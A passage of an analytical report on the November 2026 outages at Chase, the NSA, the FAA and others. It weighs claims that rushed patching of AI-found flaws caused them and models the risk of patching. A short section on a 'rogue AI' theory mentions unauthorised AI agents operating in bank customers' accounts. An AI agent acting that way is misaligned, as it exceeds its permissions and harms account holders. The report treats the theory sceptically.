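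Stein's phrase "this week's widespread tech outages" is also ambiguous. Taken literally, the phrase, which dates from a Tuesday, covers Chase, United, the NSA and Apple but not Microsoft and the FAA, whose outages began the week before. Stanciuc and Ibbetson both apply the explanation to all the outages since Thursday 12 November. What the three sources are known to have told Stein doesn't show which reading is right. There is also no sign that bankers or the NSA had inside knowledge of the FAA's routers or Apple's update.

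The report also does not specify which patches or AI models the executives and the NSA meant. Mythos is an obvious candidate for the model the bank executives meant, given the banks' work on the flaws it had exposed, but many models could find vulnerabilities by November.

### How much three anonymous sources can support

The three sources are fairly good evidence that executives and the NSA gave Congress this explanation. They were in a position to know, they agreed with each other, and Stein put his name to the story. They are much weaker evidence that the explanation is correct, since none of them is known to have worked on the systems that failed.

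Even on the first question, Stein's three sources may not be independent. Suppose a bank executive telephones the head of a committee and says that patching is probably to blame. The committee head tells a chief of staff, who tells two aides. The chief of staff and both aides could then truthfully describe the call to Stein, but their accounts would all come from the same remark, and someone could easily have dropped the word "probably" along the way. Stein may have ruled this out in his reporting, but readers can't check.

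The report is more believable because JPMorganChase's technology leaders had already warned, on 2 November, that AI was setting off urgent, large-scale repairs. Bank executives would be expected to mention this when members of Congress asked about outages two weeks later. The warning is also a reason for caution, because it means the banks had an explanation ready before anything had failed.

### Interests in the explanation

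Banks had good reasons to prefer this account. Customers who suspect a hack may move their money, and an outage caused by hurried security work looks better than one caused by neglect. The account also traces the start of the trouble to AI developers and attackers outside the bank. But if a patch took down Chase's service, regulators can ask why the bank had not tested it properly, which makes the explanation somewhat more credible than one that only helped the bank.

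The NSA protects classified US government networks as well as spying on foreign ones, so a break-in to its own internal network would severely embarrass it. Patching is a much less embarrassing explanation, and it is compatible with the agency's public phrase "scheduled routine maintenance", which might describe the same work in vaguer terms. But the NSA had a strong reason to be accurate with Congress, because the intelligence committees oversee it and can demand documents if they later suspect that it misled them.

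Congressional staff also have interests, since several members wanted new rules for AI and an explanation that begins with AI helps their case. Senator Mark Warner, who is due to become chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wants a law requiring companies to disclose AI vulnerabilities (Walsh, 2026, *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are ...*). Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, responded publicly to the bank disruptions on the day they happened (House Financial Services Committee Democrats, 2026, *Ranking Member Maxine Waters Responds to Reports of Technical Disruptions*).

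The speakers and the listeners all had some reason to like the explanation, so there may have been little pressure to test it before it reached a reporter, though none of this suggests that anyone lied.

### Reporting by other outlets

No other outlet is known to have confirmed the conversations through its own sources. Stanciuc states that The Next Web had not independently verified the story, and Starks, Ibbetson and Tangermann all cite The Washington Sun as their source for the private talks. Their articles are therefore not independent evidence that the briefings took place.

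The closest thing to confirmation comes from a spokesperson for Warner's team, who told Forlini on the record that the botched installation of patches was linked to the NSA outage and to the "banking outages" (*A failure of implementation*, Fortune, 2026). This matches what Stein's sources described. But Forlini does not report how the team knew, and she too relies on Stein for her account of the conversations with Congress.

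Reporters found separate support for part of the NSA's reported explanation. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites Clayton and multiple sources who traced the outage to patching of PHP. In *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, Matishak (2026) reports that a person familiar with the situation at the NSA told The Record on Wednesday that Clayton was right about PHP. Clayton supervises the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, so if he was blaming patches on television, the agency was quite likely telling Congress the same thing.

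Clayton's account only partly matches that of Stein's sources. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that Clayton said some systems did "not come back up" as expected after patching. Clayton described trouble restarting after patches to one language, whereas Stein's sources described a large number of patches that overwhelmed the systems. Both could have happened, since a team with many patches to install has less time to check that each machine will restart. But Clayton's remark better supports the claim that patching caused the outage than the claim about the number of patches.

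AI's role is also less certain here. Matishak wrote on Wednesday that it was still unknown whether AI or people had found the PHP vulnerability. If the NSA was installing the emergency fixes of 21 October, AI played a part, because AI-assisted audits had found those flaws. The NSA has not said which fixes it was installing, and it did not immediately respond to The Record's requests for comment that week.

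A week later, on 24 November, Moynihan of Bank of America publicly blamed recent banking glitches on cybersecurity patching related to AI, according to *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026). His statement makes Stein's account of the banks' private talks more likely, though Moynihan could have formed his view after reading the same news as everyone else.

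In *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026), the fact-checking site Crosscheck rated the central claim "Misleading" on 18 November because it came from three anonymous sources and because the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA had given different explanations in public. It also considered two other claims implied and rated them "Unproven": that patching at the speed of AI had become a systemic risk to legacy systems, and that officials had been more candid in private than in public.

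Crosscheck rated a claim that combines what people told Congress with what caused the outages. "Unproven" was a fair verdict on both parts at that date, but combining them makes "misleading" harder to justify. JPMorgan's public statement about a software bug may be evidence against patching as the cause, but it doesn't show that no banker blamed patches in private. The FAA's statement is even less relevant to the conversations, since the agency was not among those who had reportedly spoken to Congress.

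## What officials, lawmakers and security experts said on the record

Between 17 and 20 November, several officials and members of Congress also discussed the outages under their own names. Nearly all of them blamed patches or upgrades and said they saw no sign of an attack. They disagreed about AI's role and about whether the outages were related.

### Warner and Himes

Senator Warner's statement of 17 November came closest to the private account. He said AI was finding vulnerabilities "across enormous numbers of systems at unprecedented speed", which put companies and agencies under pressure to patch at once. He said the evidence so far pointed to "legitimate efforts to secure our systems, not malicious activity", but called this view preliminary. IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) points out that he did not name any system, disclose technical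 findings or establish a common cause.

Warner's spokesperson went further when speaking to Forlini and blamed botched patches for specific failures at the NSA and the banks. Warner's staff may well have heard about NSANet from the agency, but they had no similar access to Chase.

On 19 November Warner said there was "no evidence this is an AI-generated attack" (Thompson, 2026, *Warner on recent tech outages*), but he blamed AI for the surge in vulnerabilities.

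Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, was much more cautious. On 18 November he said it was "possible" that faster discovery and patching "could cause more frequent outages". Starks lists him among those who thought AI-driven discovery was at least partly to blame, but the remarks Starks quotes are about what might happen in general. Himes did not say that a patch had caused any of that week's failures. He also defended the "breakneck pace of patching" as vital.

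### Clayton, Rubio and Mullin

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told CNBC on 17 November that many organisations were patching legacy systems at around the same time, and that "taking them down and bringing them back up" leads to hiccups, the Associated Press reported.

He said on Fox that systems had not restarted after PHP patches. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that he tied those patches to the previous month's PHP alert and said this was "what has happened at the NSA today". If he was right, the NSA was fixing flaws that AI had helped to find, which would make its outage the best-documented case of an AI-found vulnerability leading to a failure.

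The evidence of haste is weaker. NSANet failed 27 days after PHP's emergency fixes came out, during what the agency called scheduled maintenance. That suggests a planned installation more than a rushed one, though a large agency might need four weeks even if it hurries. The disruption lasted three days, according to Matishak.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke to reporters in Manila on Wednesday 18 November, local time. He said that when companies patch vulnerabilities, they can create a "short-term disruption in the way your system works" (Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*). When a reporter asked about AI's role, Rubio said he did not want to speculate (Nava (2026), in *Rubio insists ‘zero evidence’ that widespread US tech outages, cyberattacks are linked*).

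Later that day Clayton testified at the House Homeland Security Committee's annual hearing on worldwide threats, alongside Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin and the FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia. All three repeatedly denied that hackers were responsible. They cited patching as a cause but, as Starks notes, did not say that AI had found the flaws.

Clayton said the rate of patching and upgrading was rising because of "advancements in compute, and in applications". He said attackers were using these advances to scan for vulnerabilities, and some sophisticated financial institutions were using them to fight back. He was probably describing AI, though he didn't use the word. Matishak (2026) read it that way in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*, and listed "emerging AI capabilities" among the causes the witnesses gave.

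The witnesses may have avoided the word because of Mullin. Earlier that week he had suggested on Fox News that AI was behind the outages, and colleagues in the administration quietly criticised him for it, according to *Mullin faces internal criticism over outage claims* (Stan, 2026). At the hearing he dropped the theory and said he was "98 percent confident" that no adversary had hacked the systems. He also planned a call with companies about warning customers before large upgrades, but said the government would not pressure them to give such warnings.

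Members of both parties pressed Mullin to hire more people at CISA. He had no update on hiring, and said the agency could carry out its mission despite the cuts because of new technology, which he did not identify.

The table lists the speakers roughly in order of how far their words support the private account.

| Speaker | Explanation | Link to AI-found vulnerabilities | Outages named |
|---|---|---|---|
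| Warner's spokesperson | Botched patches | Yes, in Forlini's paraphrase | NSA and "banking outages" |
| Warner | Pressure to patch many systems at once | Yes | None |
| Clayton | Patching and upgrading of old systems | Only indirectly | NSA |
| Walkinshaw | "Frantically patching" as attacks increase | Not in the words quoted | None |
| Rubio | A separate cause for each outage; patching can disrupt systems briefly | Declined to speculate about AI | None for patching |
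| Himes | Faster patching could cause more outages | Faster discovery, as a possibility | None |
| Mullin | First AI that rewrites code, then maintenance | No | None for patching |

### Whether the outages were connected

At the hearing, Clayton called the incidents "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes", according to The Straits Times' *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (2026). The other two witnesses also said the outages were unconnected (KSL's *Takeaways from Mullin's testimony on cyber outages, the Texas-LSU flight and immigration*). Rubio had said the same in Manila. Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, told Clayton that the outages "are not coincidences, and they are connected to cybersecurity". He said that attacks were "exploding", so everyone was patching frantically.

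Clayton and Walkinshaw could both be right, because an outage has an immediate cause, such as a faulty update, and an underlying cause that led to it, such as pressure to install updates quickly.

If a heatwave leads a whole city to turn on its air conditioning, a transformer might burn out in one district and a cable might fail in another. Repairing the transformer wouldn't fix the cable, but the extra demand for power would have caused both faults. Similarly, a bank's buggy patch and a spy agency's failed restart could be separate faults that both arose because their owners were working through the same flood of vulnerabilities.

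It is harder to show that the outages of 12 to 17 November had such a shared cause. The NSA outage fits this explanation well if Clayton was right. Microsoft's is doubtful, because the faulty fix dated from July and the company did not tell Grantham-Philips and colleagues what it was for. The FAA's fits badly, because according to Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, a contractor was replacing copper wiring with fibre, which is modernisation and has no obvious link to AI-found flaws.

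Changes and repairs to systems would account for more of the outages than Walkinshaw's explanation does. Lichtenberg writes that most of the trouble happened "while someone was changing or fixing something", often on old equipment. Clayton similarly told the committee that networks mixing old and new equipment are hard to upgrade. But organisations change their systems every week, and these changes often cause outages in ordinary times too, so this explanation is much weaker than Walkinshaw's on why the outages came together in November.

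The administration also sounded more certain than it could have been. Rubio said there was "no reason to believe at all" that any of the incidents were related, but he also said the reason for a failure was known in "some cases". The FAA was still looking for the root cause of its outage. Until investigators know why each system failed, they can say only that they have found no connection.

### What the security experts thought

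Most experts reporters quoted agreed with Warner. Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, wrote on X that some of the outages were "a consequence of a deluge of patches". Jeff Collins, who runs the IT company WanAware, told Forlini that AI finds vulnerabilities "at machine speed" while testing remains "stuck at human speed".

The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) quotes Yuval Itzchakov, a co-founder of A Security, which automates attacks on its customers' systems to find weaknesses. He said emergency patches often go into core infrastructure within hours, without full testing. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said AI was helping companies find ten times more vulnerabilities and that "when patching at scale, some can cause problems". She is now a partner at Andreessen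 Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

These people know the industry, and Arora probably hears from many large customers. But a company that sells security products or testing tools gains when customers worry about patches, and an investor in AI gains if the public thinks it mainly helps defenders. None of them is known to have examined the systems that failed. Their agreement is good evidence that rushed patching is a common problem, but weak evidence about what happened at Chase on 16 November.

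Cliff Steinhauer, who works for the non-profit National Cybersecurity Alliance and so has less of a commercial interest, also said that staff were applying more fixes than they could fully test. He compared patching to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than letting the bridge collapse. He hoped that the number of flaws would peak and then fall as companies repaired their software, but Nathan Calvin of Encode expected better models to keep finding more. Who is right depends on how many flaws remain and how much harder they are to find.

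John Cosgrove, head of the consultancy Walden Advisory, put more of the blame on the banks. In his view, they had used AI to cut costs in the short term and built up a "technical deficit" that left them unable to keep up with the pace of change. His account is less flattering to the banks than the one their executives reportedly gave Congress. He did not name a specific bank.

Some accounts were more cautious. The same Reuters story in The Straits Times opens by saying that the causes of the outages "remain unclear", although it calls patching a likely major factor. The cybersecurity writer Nicole Perlroth warned of a "vulnpocalypse" and "unprecedented technological instability", but she said that what she was hearing did not contradict the official view that "screwy updates" had caused most of the breakage.

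Lichtenberg checked Perlroth's warning against the available figures. One recount of the CVE catalogue found 89,849 entries from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025, but the entries do not record whether AI found a flaw. The recount also found that the number of flaws that most urgently needed patching, those attackers were already using or probably would use, had not grown much.

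This last finding weakens the private account, which depends on a rise in urgent patches, not just in patches overall. The account could still be right if organisations had stopped trusting the usual ratings of which flaws were urgent. They had some reason to distrust them, since Anthropic's researchers had used Mythos to attack flaws that Microsoft rated unlikely targets. Fear of such attacks could have caused a rush to patch even if the number of demonstrably dangerous flaws had barely changed.

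### A cyberattack

The main argument that the outages were an attack was their timing. Laura Loomer, a right-wing activist and Trump supporter, wrote that they were "very clearly a coordinated cyber attack" and that the country's leaders were lying. She offered no evidence, according to *Rubio says 'zero' information that US outages are linked* (Price and Cooper, 2026). Others made more measured calls for information, including Karoline Leavitt, Trump's former press secretary, who told the White House that "transparency is key".

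The administration had hurt its own credibility when Duffy and Mullin gave different explanations of the ground stop and President Trump said of the Chase outage that "things like that happen". Real attacks were also taking place. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that a person familiar with the matter told the Associated Press on 24 November that attackers had breached an unclassified CIA system. That breach gave the attackers access to information, but nobody has tied it to the outages.

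Investigators had traced the flood of traffic behind the FAA's failure to two of the agency's own sites. Of the November outages, this one looked most like an attack, because flooding a network is a common way to disable it. An attacker could in principle have caused the flood from inside, but a malfunctioning new router is a much simpler explanation.

Raia told the committee that the FBI's cyber teams had been involved "from day one" and had found no indication of malicious activity in any of the incidents. The witnesses also saw no sign that attackers were exploiting the time it takes to patch. Officials have an interest in calming the public, so Warner's agreement is stronger evidence than another denial from the administration. He is an opposition senator with access to classified information and would have gained politically from exposing a cover-up.

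Mullin did not explain how he arrived at "98 percent," so it should not be treated as a measurement. But a coordinated attack is very unlikely. Several companies and agencies would have to have missed it or lied about it, and Microsoft would have to have published a detailed, false account of its own software bug.

### Rogue AI and AI-written patches

On Fox News, Mullin mixed up several ways AI might have caused the outages. He said an unnamed "guy in the tech industry" had blamed "the SI", short for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Mullin then described a program that writes code and "self-fixes", and compared it to changing one part of a house and finding that everything else has to change too. He concluded, "That kind of makes sense to me." Tangermann (2026) quotes the exchange at length in *Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI*.

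One possible reading is rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts without anyone's permission. This fear had some background. Leeman (2026) reports in *Rogue AI Agents Accessing U.S. Bank Accounts* that in October, major banks were detecting unauthorised AI agents operating in customers' accounts. Tangermann notes that the FAA had begun rolling out an AI tool for routing aircraft only days before the ground stop.

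Neither fact is strong evidence that AI caused the outages. An agent that can operate a customer's account does not necessarily have the ability to break the bank's hardware, and the FAA's investigators found the fault in its communications network, not in the routing tool. Duffy denied that AI was to blame for the ground stop. Microsoft denied that its outage was related to AI or agents, and Walsh reports that Warner did not believe a rogue AI was responsible either.

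Mullin's house comparison fits faulty AI-written patches better. This idea deserves more attention than rogue AI because companies do use AI to draft repairs. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is "not quite as good at creating patches for bugs" as it is at exploiting them. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that an AI tool may not detect "what else breaks" when someone fixes a flaw, and the person who approves the patch may not know.

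These are reasons to expect that AI-written patches will sometimes cause outages, but none of the affected organisations has publicly said that AI wrote the change that failed. Microsoft's denial is the closest thing to evidence that AI did not write it. But the company posted the denial on 13 November, two days before it published its finding about the July fix, and did not say who or what had written that fix. The most natural reading is still that AI had no part in it.

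Mullin also suggested that AI works too fast for older programs. Raj Rajarajan, who directs the Institute for Cyber Security at City St George's, University of London, argued more carefully that much digital infrastructure was not designed for the "computational demands of large-scale AI services". This could well cause outages in future, but it does not match Microsoft's account, in which the load rose because servers had dropped out, not because traffic had increased.

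### Chance

Several unrelated faults may also have fallen close together by chance. Large organisations often have outages, so whether six in six days is surprising depends on how many there are in an ordinary week. The best test would be to compare that week with earlier ones, using outage counts from companies that monitor networks.

The chance of a cluster of outages depends heavily on how often they normally happen. Suppose outages big enough for national news happen independently, once a week on average. The chance of six or more in a given six-day period is then about 1 in 3,800, so such a cluster would happen roughly once in sixty years. At three a week, the chance is about 1 in 21, and such clusters would happen around three times a year. This is a rough calculation, and both rates are invented, though not absurd.

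Another reason the count reached six is that reporters were looking for more failures after the Microsoft outage and the ground stop. United's outage delayed departures for only about an hour, and Marriott's trouble with sign-ins on its website and app made the news on 17 November. In a quiet month, few people outside the affected companies would have heard of either.

Chance is a less convincing explanation for the FAA and NSA failures than for a handful of common ones. The country had not had a longer ground stop since 2001, and a three-day disruption to the NSA's classified network is also rare. The two could still have happened in the same week by coincidence.

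## How a rush of patches can take a working system down

The private account holds only if patches can stop systems that were working well, and they clearly can. A normal installation procedure exists largely to prevent this, and rushing causes harm mostly by cutting that procedure short.

### A normal installation

*Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out the usual steps for patching. The list below adds staged release, which most large organisations also use, and follows an imaginary bank that receives an operating system patch for its 5,000 servers.

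1. Inventory. Staff look up which servers run the affected software, and in which version. If the list is out of date, they miss some machines, or patch one whose special role nobody remembers.
2. Testing. They confirm that the patch is genuine, install it on a test copy of the system and run the bank's main programs. With less time they run fewer programs, and they miss faults that appear only under heavy load or at the end of the month.
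3. Staged release. They install the patch on 50 servers, wait, go on to 500, and then do the rest. If they do everything in one night, a faulty patch reaches all 5,000 servers before anyone has seen it fail.
4. Restart and verification. Many patches take effect only when a program or the whole machine restarts. Staff then check that the patch is in place and the server is doing its job. If they skip this, they may first hear of a dead server from customers the next morning.
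5. Monitoring. For some days they watch for errors and slow responses. If they install ten more patches in that time, they will struggle to tell which one caused a new error.
6. Rollback. If something goes wrong, they uninstall the patch, return to the previous version or restore the server from a backup. This is much harder if nobody made a fresh backup, or if later patches depend on the faulty one.

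Even a team that isn't rushed will miss some problems. Souppaya and Scarfone warn that testing can take a lot of staff time and still overlook problems. The Microsoft fix that froze gateway servers in November had run without trouble for more than three months, so a few extra days of caution would not have revealed the bug.

### What goes wrong

A security patch often blocks something that the software used to allow and that another program may still need. For example, a patch might switch off an outdated form of encryption because attackers can break it. An old payment terminal that supports only that form can then no longer connect to the bank, even though the patch worked as intended.

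A faulty patch does wider damage when it changes a part that many programs share. Yuval Itzchakov of A Security told Reuters that emergency patches are "intrusive by design" because they change "runtimes, kernels and network components". A runtime is the software that runs programs written in a particular language, and a kernel is the core of an operating system. A bug in the kernel can stop everything on the machine, not just one program.

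Restarting is itself risky, especially for legacy systems. A server may have run for years without a restart, and in that time somebody may have started a vital program by hand and never recorded it, or changed a setting that takes effect only at start-up. The restart exposes all these mistakes at once, so it can fail even if the patch is perfect. Clayton described this kind of trouble at the NSA.

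Patches can also interfere with each other. One might slow a database slightly by making it check every request, while another shortens the time a web server waits for the database to answer. Each passes its own test, but together they make requests fail. The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of patches. 170 patches form 14,365 pairs, and 1,400 form 979,300. Most pairs affect unrelated software and can't interact, but no team could test more than a small fraction of the rest.

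### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

An update that is harmless in itself can expose an old fault. The best-known example came from CrowdStrike, a security company whose Falcon program watches computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024, one of its updates crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices. These were under 1% of all Windows devices, but the crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines, according to TechTarget's article *CrowdStrike*.

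CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files of rules for recognising attacks. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that dated from February. A new type of rule had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed because the tests and the first rules all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value.

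One of the new rules of 19 July did require a specific 21st value. CrowdStrike's checking tool passed it, because the tool was also written as if there would be 21 values. When Falcon tried to read the missing one, it read past the end of its list and crashed. Part of Falcon runs in the Windows kernel, so the whole computer crashed too.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to the times in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. That was too late for machines already restarting and crashing in a loop. By 29 July about 99% of Falcon installations on Windows were back online. The company then began releasing these files in stages, starting with a small trial group, and let customers choose when and where to receive them.

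The case proves that one faulty update can stop hospitals and airlines within minutes. It is weaker support for the idea that a rush of patches caused outages in 2026, because the update was not part of a rush and did not fix a vulnerability. The update went out "as part of regular operations", according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

CrowdStrike had designed these files to respond to new threats quickly, so they reached customers with fewer safeguards than a new version of the program would have had. A bank that creates a fast route for urgent patches makes a similar choice.

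### Two meanings of "overwhelmed"

The congressional official Stein quoted did not specify whether the machines or the procedures for checking patches were overloaded. Patching can overload the machines because a server can't serve customers while it restarts, which reduces capacity. For example, if ten servers share enough work to keep seven fully busy and staff take two out for patching, the other eight run at about 88% of capacity, which is uncomfortable but workable. If staff take out four, the remaining six face about 117% of what they can handle. Requests pile up, and if one of the six crashes, the other five have even more to do.

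Bringing machines back into service can cause a second overload, as it did when waiting traffic swamped Microsoft's restarted servers. Patching a few machines at a time prevents both problems, but it takes longer.

Forlini took the other view and wrote that IT teams were overwhelmed with fixes. A team with 600 hours a month for testing can spend about three and a half hours on each of 170 patches, but only about 26 minutes on each of 1,400.

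There is some evidence that patching work grew suddenly. *AI Cybersecurity After the Executive Order* (Congressional Internet Caucus Academy, 2026) records a June panel with Ari Schwartz, who runs the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group. He said that one member with early access to Mythos had needed about 50 urgent patches two years before and now faced 40 serious flaws a day, with fewer staff. He called this a 300-fold increase, which is correct if the 50 were a yearly total. The company is anonymous and its figure may come from an exceptional period, though Schwartz said that two other members were in the same range.

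That company had to write the patches as well as install them. The rush can therefore start with the software maker, and customers may receive patches that were tested less than usual even before those customers rush to install them.

Overloaded machines and overloaded staff should leave different evidence. Overloaded machines show up in traffic and capacity records, and they recover once the load falls. An overloaded team lets through ordinary bugs that look like any other month's, and each one stays until somebody removes it. The claim that the trouble was temporary fits overloaded machines slightly better. But the experts who spoke to reporters mostly described overworked staff, and both problems can easily occur together, since a tired team is more likely to restart too many servers at once.

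### How the risk grows with the number of patches

Suppose, using an invented failure rate, that each patch has a 0.1% chance of causing a serious failure, independently of the others. The chance that *n* patches all go well is then 0.999ⁿ, so the chance of at least one serious failure is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 16% for 170 patches, roughly Microsoft's count for October 2025, and about 75% for 1,400, roughly its count a year later.

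The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Patches installed | Chance that each causes a serious failure | Chance of at least one serious failure |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | 0.1% | 16% |
| 1,400 | 0.1% | 75% |
| 1,400, tested less well | 0.2% | 94% |
| 1,400, if patches are safer than assumed | 0.01% | 13% |
| 100 chosen from the 1,400 | 0.1% | 10% |

The 0.1% figure has the weakest support. Souppaya and Scarfone say that most responses to vulnerabilities, including patches, cause no operational problems, but that would be true whether the rate of problems were 0.01% or 10%.

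The model also treats every fixed flaw as a separate patch that everyone installs. But no organisation uses all of Microsoft's products, and Windows machines receive most of the month's fixes in one package, so 75% is too high for almost any customer.

Failures also don't happen independently. If one shared weakness usually makes seven patches fail together, the 1,400 patches still cause 1.4 failures on average, but the chance of having any drops to about 18%. Most months would then have no failures, and a few would have several at once. Interference between patches raises the risk, and so does hurried testing, as the third row of the table shows.

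A failure can also be contained before it causes an outage. If staged release catches nine out of ten serious failures while they affect only a few machines, the 75% risk falls to about 13%. The same large batch could therefore pose a modest risk to an organisation that releases patches in stages, but a severe one to an organisation that has stopped doing so to save time.

### Patching quickly or waiting

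Souppaya and Scarfone describe a trade-off between installing patches quickly, which gives attackers less time but makes disruption more likely, and testing them first, which has the opposite effects. They lean towards patching, because an organisation can largely control disruption from a patch but not from a break-in.

Recent data on break-ins support them. In 31% of the data breaches that the telecoms company Verizon studied for its 2026 report, attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability, which was the most common way in. The median time to install a patch had grown by 11 days, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*.

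The usual compromise is to rush only the patches for flaws that attackers are likely to use. VulnCheck's figures strongly support this approach, since by mid-November attackers had used only 1.4% of the vulnerabilities published in 2026. If a bank could pick out the dangerous 1.4% of 1,400 patches, it would have to rush about 20. In the calculation above, the chance of a serious failure among those 20 is only 2%.

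The gap between flaws patched and flaws exploited looks even wider in Microsoft's releases. Cisco Talos, the research arm of the network company Cisco, found that attackers had exploited only one of the flaws in the October release and three of those in September's, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*.

The US government has already adopted this approach. On 10 June, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and let them put off the rest. Agencies must consider whether a machine is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control it would give them. The shortest deadline is three days, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive Improving How Federal Agencies Prioritize the Reduction*. The order covers civilian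 agencies such as the FAA, but not banks or the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department.

The 1.4% needs some care, because the percentage can fall while the number of attacks rises. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, so the published total has grown partly because people file more entries. For this reason, Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerabilities, does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number published.

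The number of vulnerabilities known to have been attacked seems to have risen. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* counted 495 for which the first evidence of attacks appeared between January and June, or about 80 a month. If the company's mid-November total of 1,363 follows the same rules, the rate since the end of June has been roughly 190 a month. Talos found much slower growth, with additions to CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws up 37% in a year while published vulnerabilities rose 105%. That catalogue is narrower than VulnCheck's, and neither source can count attacks that nobody has detected.

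### Whether AI leaves time to choose

The main objection to choosing what to patch first is that it takes time, and models like Mythos can write working attacks before defenders have finished choosing. Schwartz also criticised the standard severity scores, arguing that an attacker can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. If he is right, a bank that leaves minor flaws unpatched may still be open to such an attack.

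The measurements partly support this. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing as exploited fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Google's researchers found that hackers were getting better at using AI to study patches and attack the flaws those patches fix. The researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities by the end of August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig's article *Google* (2026).

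But 80 days is still far longer than the three days that Microsoft recommended. The number of flaws that attackers used within a month of publication also held steady, at roughly 200. Attackers had used only 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities that VulnCheck traced to AI tools, so the flaws AI found were not unusually dangerous. A VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them (Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). However, these figures stop in June, before Microsoft's very large releases and the arrival of several newer models.

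A more worrying case from November involves OpenEMR, free medical records software used by an estimated 100,000 medical providers. VulnCheck set up deliberately vulnerable copies as decoys in seven countries. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began using five newly published flaws within 24 hours. By 4 December the decoys had recorded attacks on eight OpenEMR flaws, none of which was in CISA's catalogue. A clinic that used the catalogue to decide what to patch would have left all eight open.

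This is another reason not to rely on a list of past attacks, but it is a poor argument for rushing every patch. OpenEMR servers exposed to the internet would rank high under CISA's first criterion even without a known attack. Patching the same flaw on a machine deep inside a hospital's network could probably wait for a proper test. Customers can't easily split up a monthly Windows package, so their practical choice is also which machines to patch first.

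Faster patching can't solve the whole problem. About 23% of the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's half-year data were attacked on or before the day they were published. Until an organisation has a patch it trusts, it can only limit the damage from such flaws, for example by switching off the vulnerable feature or cutting the machine off from most of the network. myITforum's *Patching under AI pressure* (2026), a guide for administrators published the day after Microsoft's November release, recommends such containment whenever a team can't patch fast enough. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation did something similar in October when they limited access to their sites. Users lose some of the service, as they would in an outage, but the organisation decides when that starts and can quickly reverse it.

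## Where the private account and the public explanations conflict

Chase publicly blamed a software bug for its outage, and the NSA described trouble during routine maintenance. According to The Washington Sun's three sources, by the evening of 17 November bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that rushed patches caused the week's failures. The public explanations may have been false, but they could also differ from the private account and still be true.

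### Contradiction, omission and difference of level

Suppose a railway tells passengers that their train is late because a signal failed. An engineer privately tells the transport minister that the signal failed because a crew had replaced its cable in a hurry. These accounts differ in level, since the railway gave the immediate cause and the engineer gave the underlying one. If the railway had said only that the train was delayed during engineering work, it would have omitted the signal failure. If it had said that nobody had touched the signal for a year, it would have contradicted the engineer.

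A simple test for contradiction is to look for a single course of events that would make both accounts true. If there is one only when a word is given an unusual meaning, some conflict probably remains.

A short public statement that doesn't mention patches is poor evidence that no patch was involved. Suppose a patch and some other cause were equally likely before Chase spoke, and that a bank whose patch had gone wrong would leave this out of a one-sentence statement four times in five. Chase's omission then lowers the chance of a patch only from 50% to about 44%. If a long technical report would leave out the patch only one time in ten, the omission would lower the chance from 50% to about 9%. These numbers are invented, but they show why Microsoft's final report and the FAA's testimony to Congress can settle much more than the brief statements from Chase and the NSA.

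### Which outages the private account covers

Stein's phrase "this week's widespread tech outages" might not cover Microsoft or the FAA. The part of his story that Slashdot reprinted also suggests a narrow scope, because it presents the private account alongside public explanations from Chase and the NSA and a remark by Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin about old computers in general. Stanciuc applies the account more widely but does not list United or Workday.

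A comparison is therefore most meaningful for Chase and the NSA. In the other cases, a mismatch may mean only that nobody in the private conversations discussed that outage.

Stanciuc also relays a Wall Street Journal report that most of the affected organisations blamed system upgrades that had gone wrong. In these general terms, the public and private explanations are close, but they differ on whether the changes were security patches and whether anybody had rushed them.

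### JPMorgan Chase

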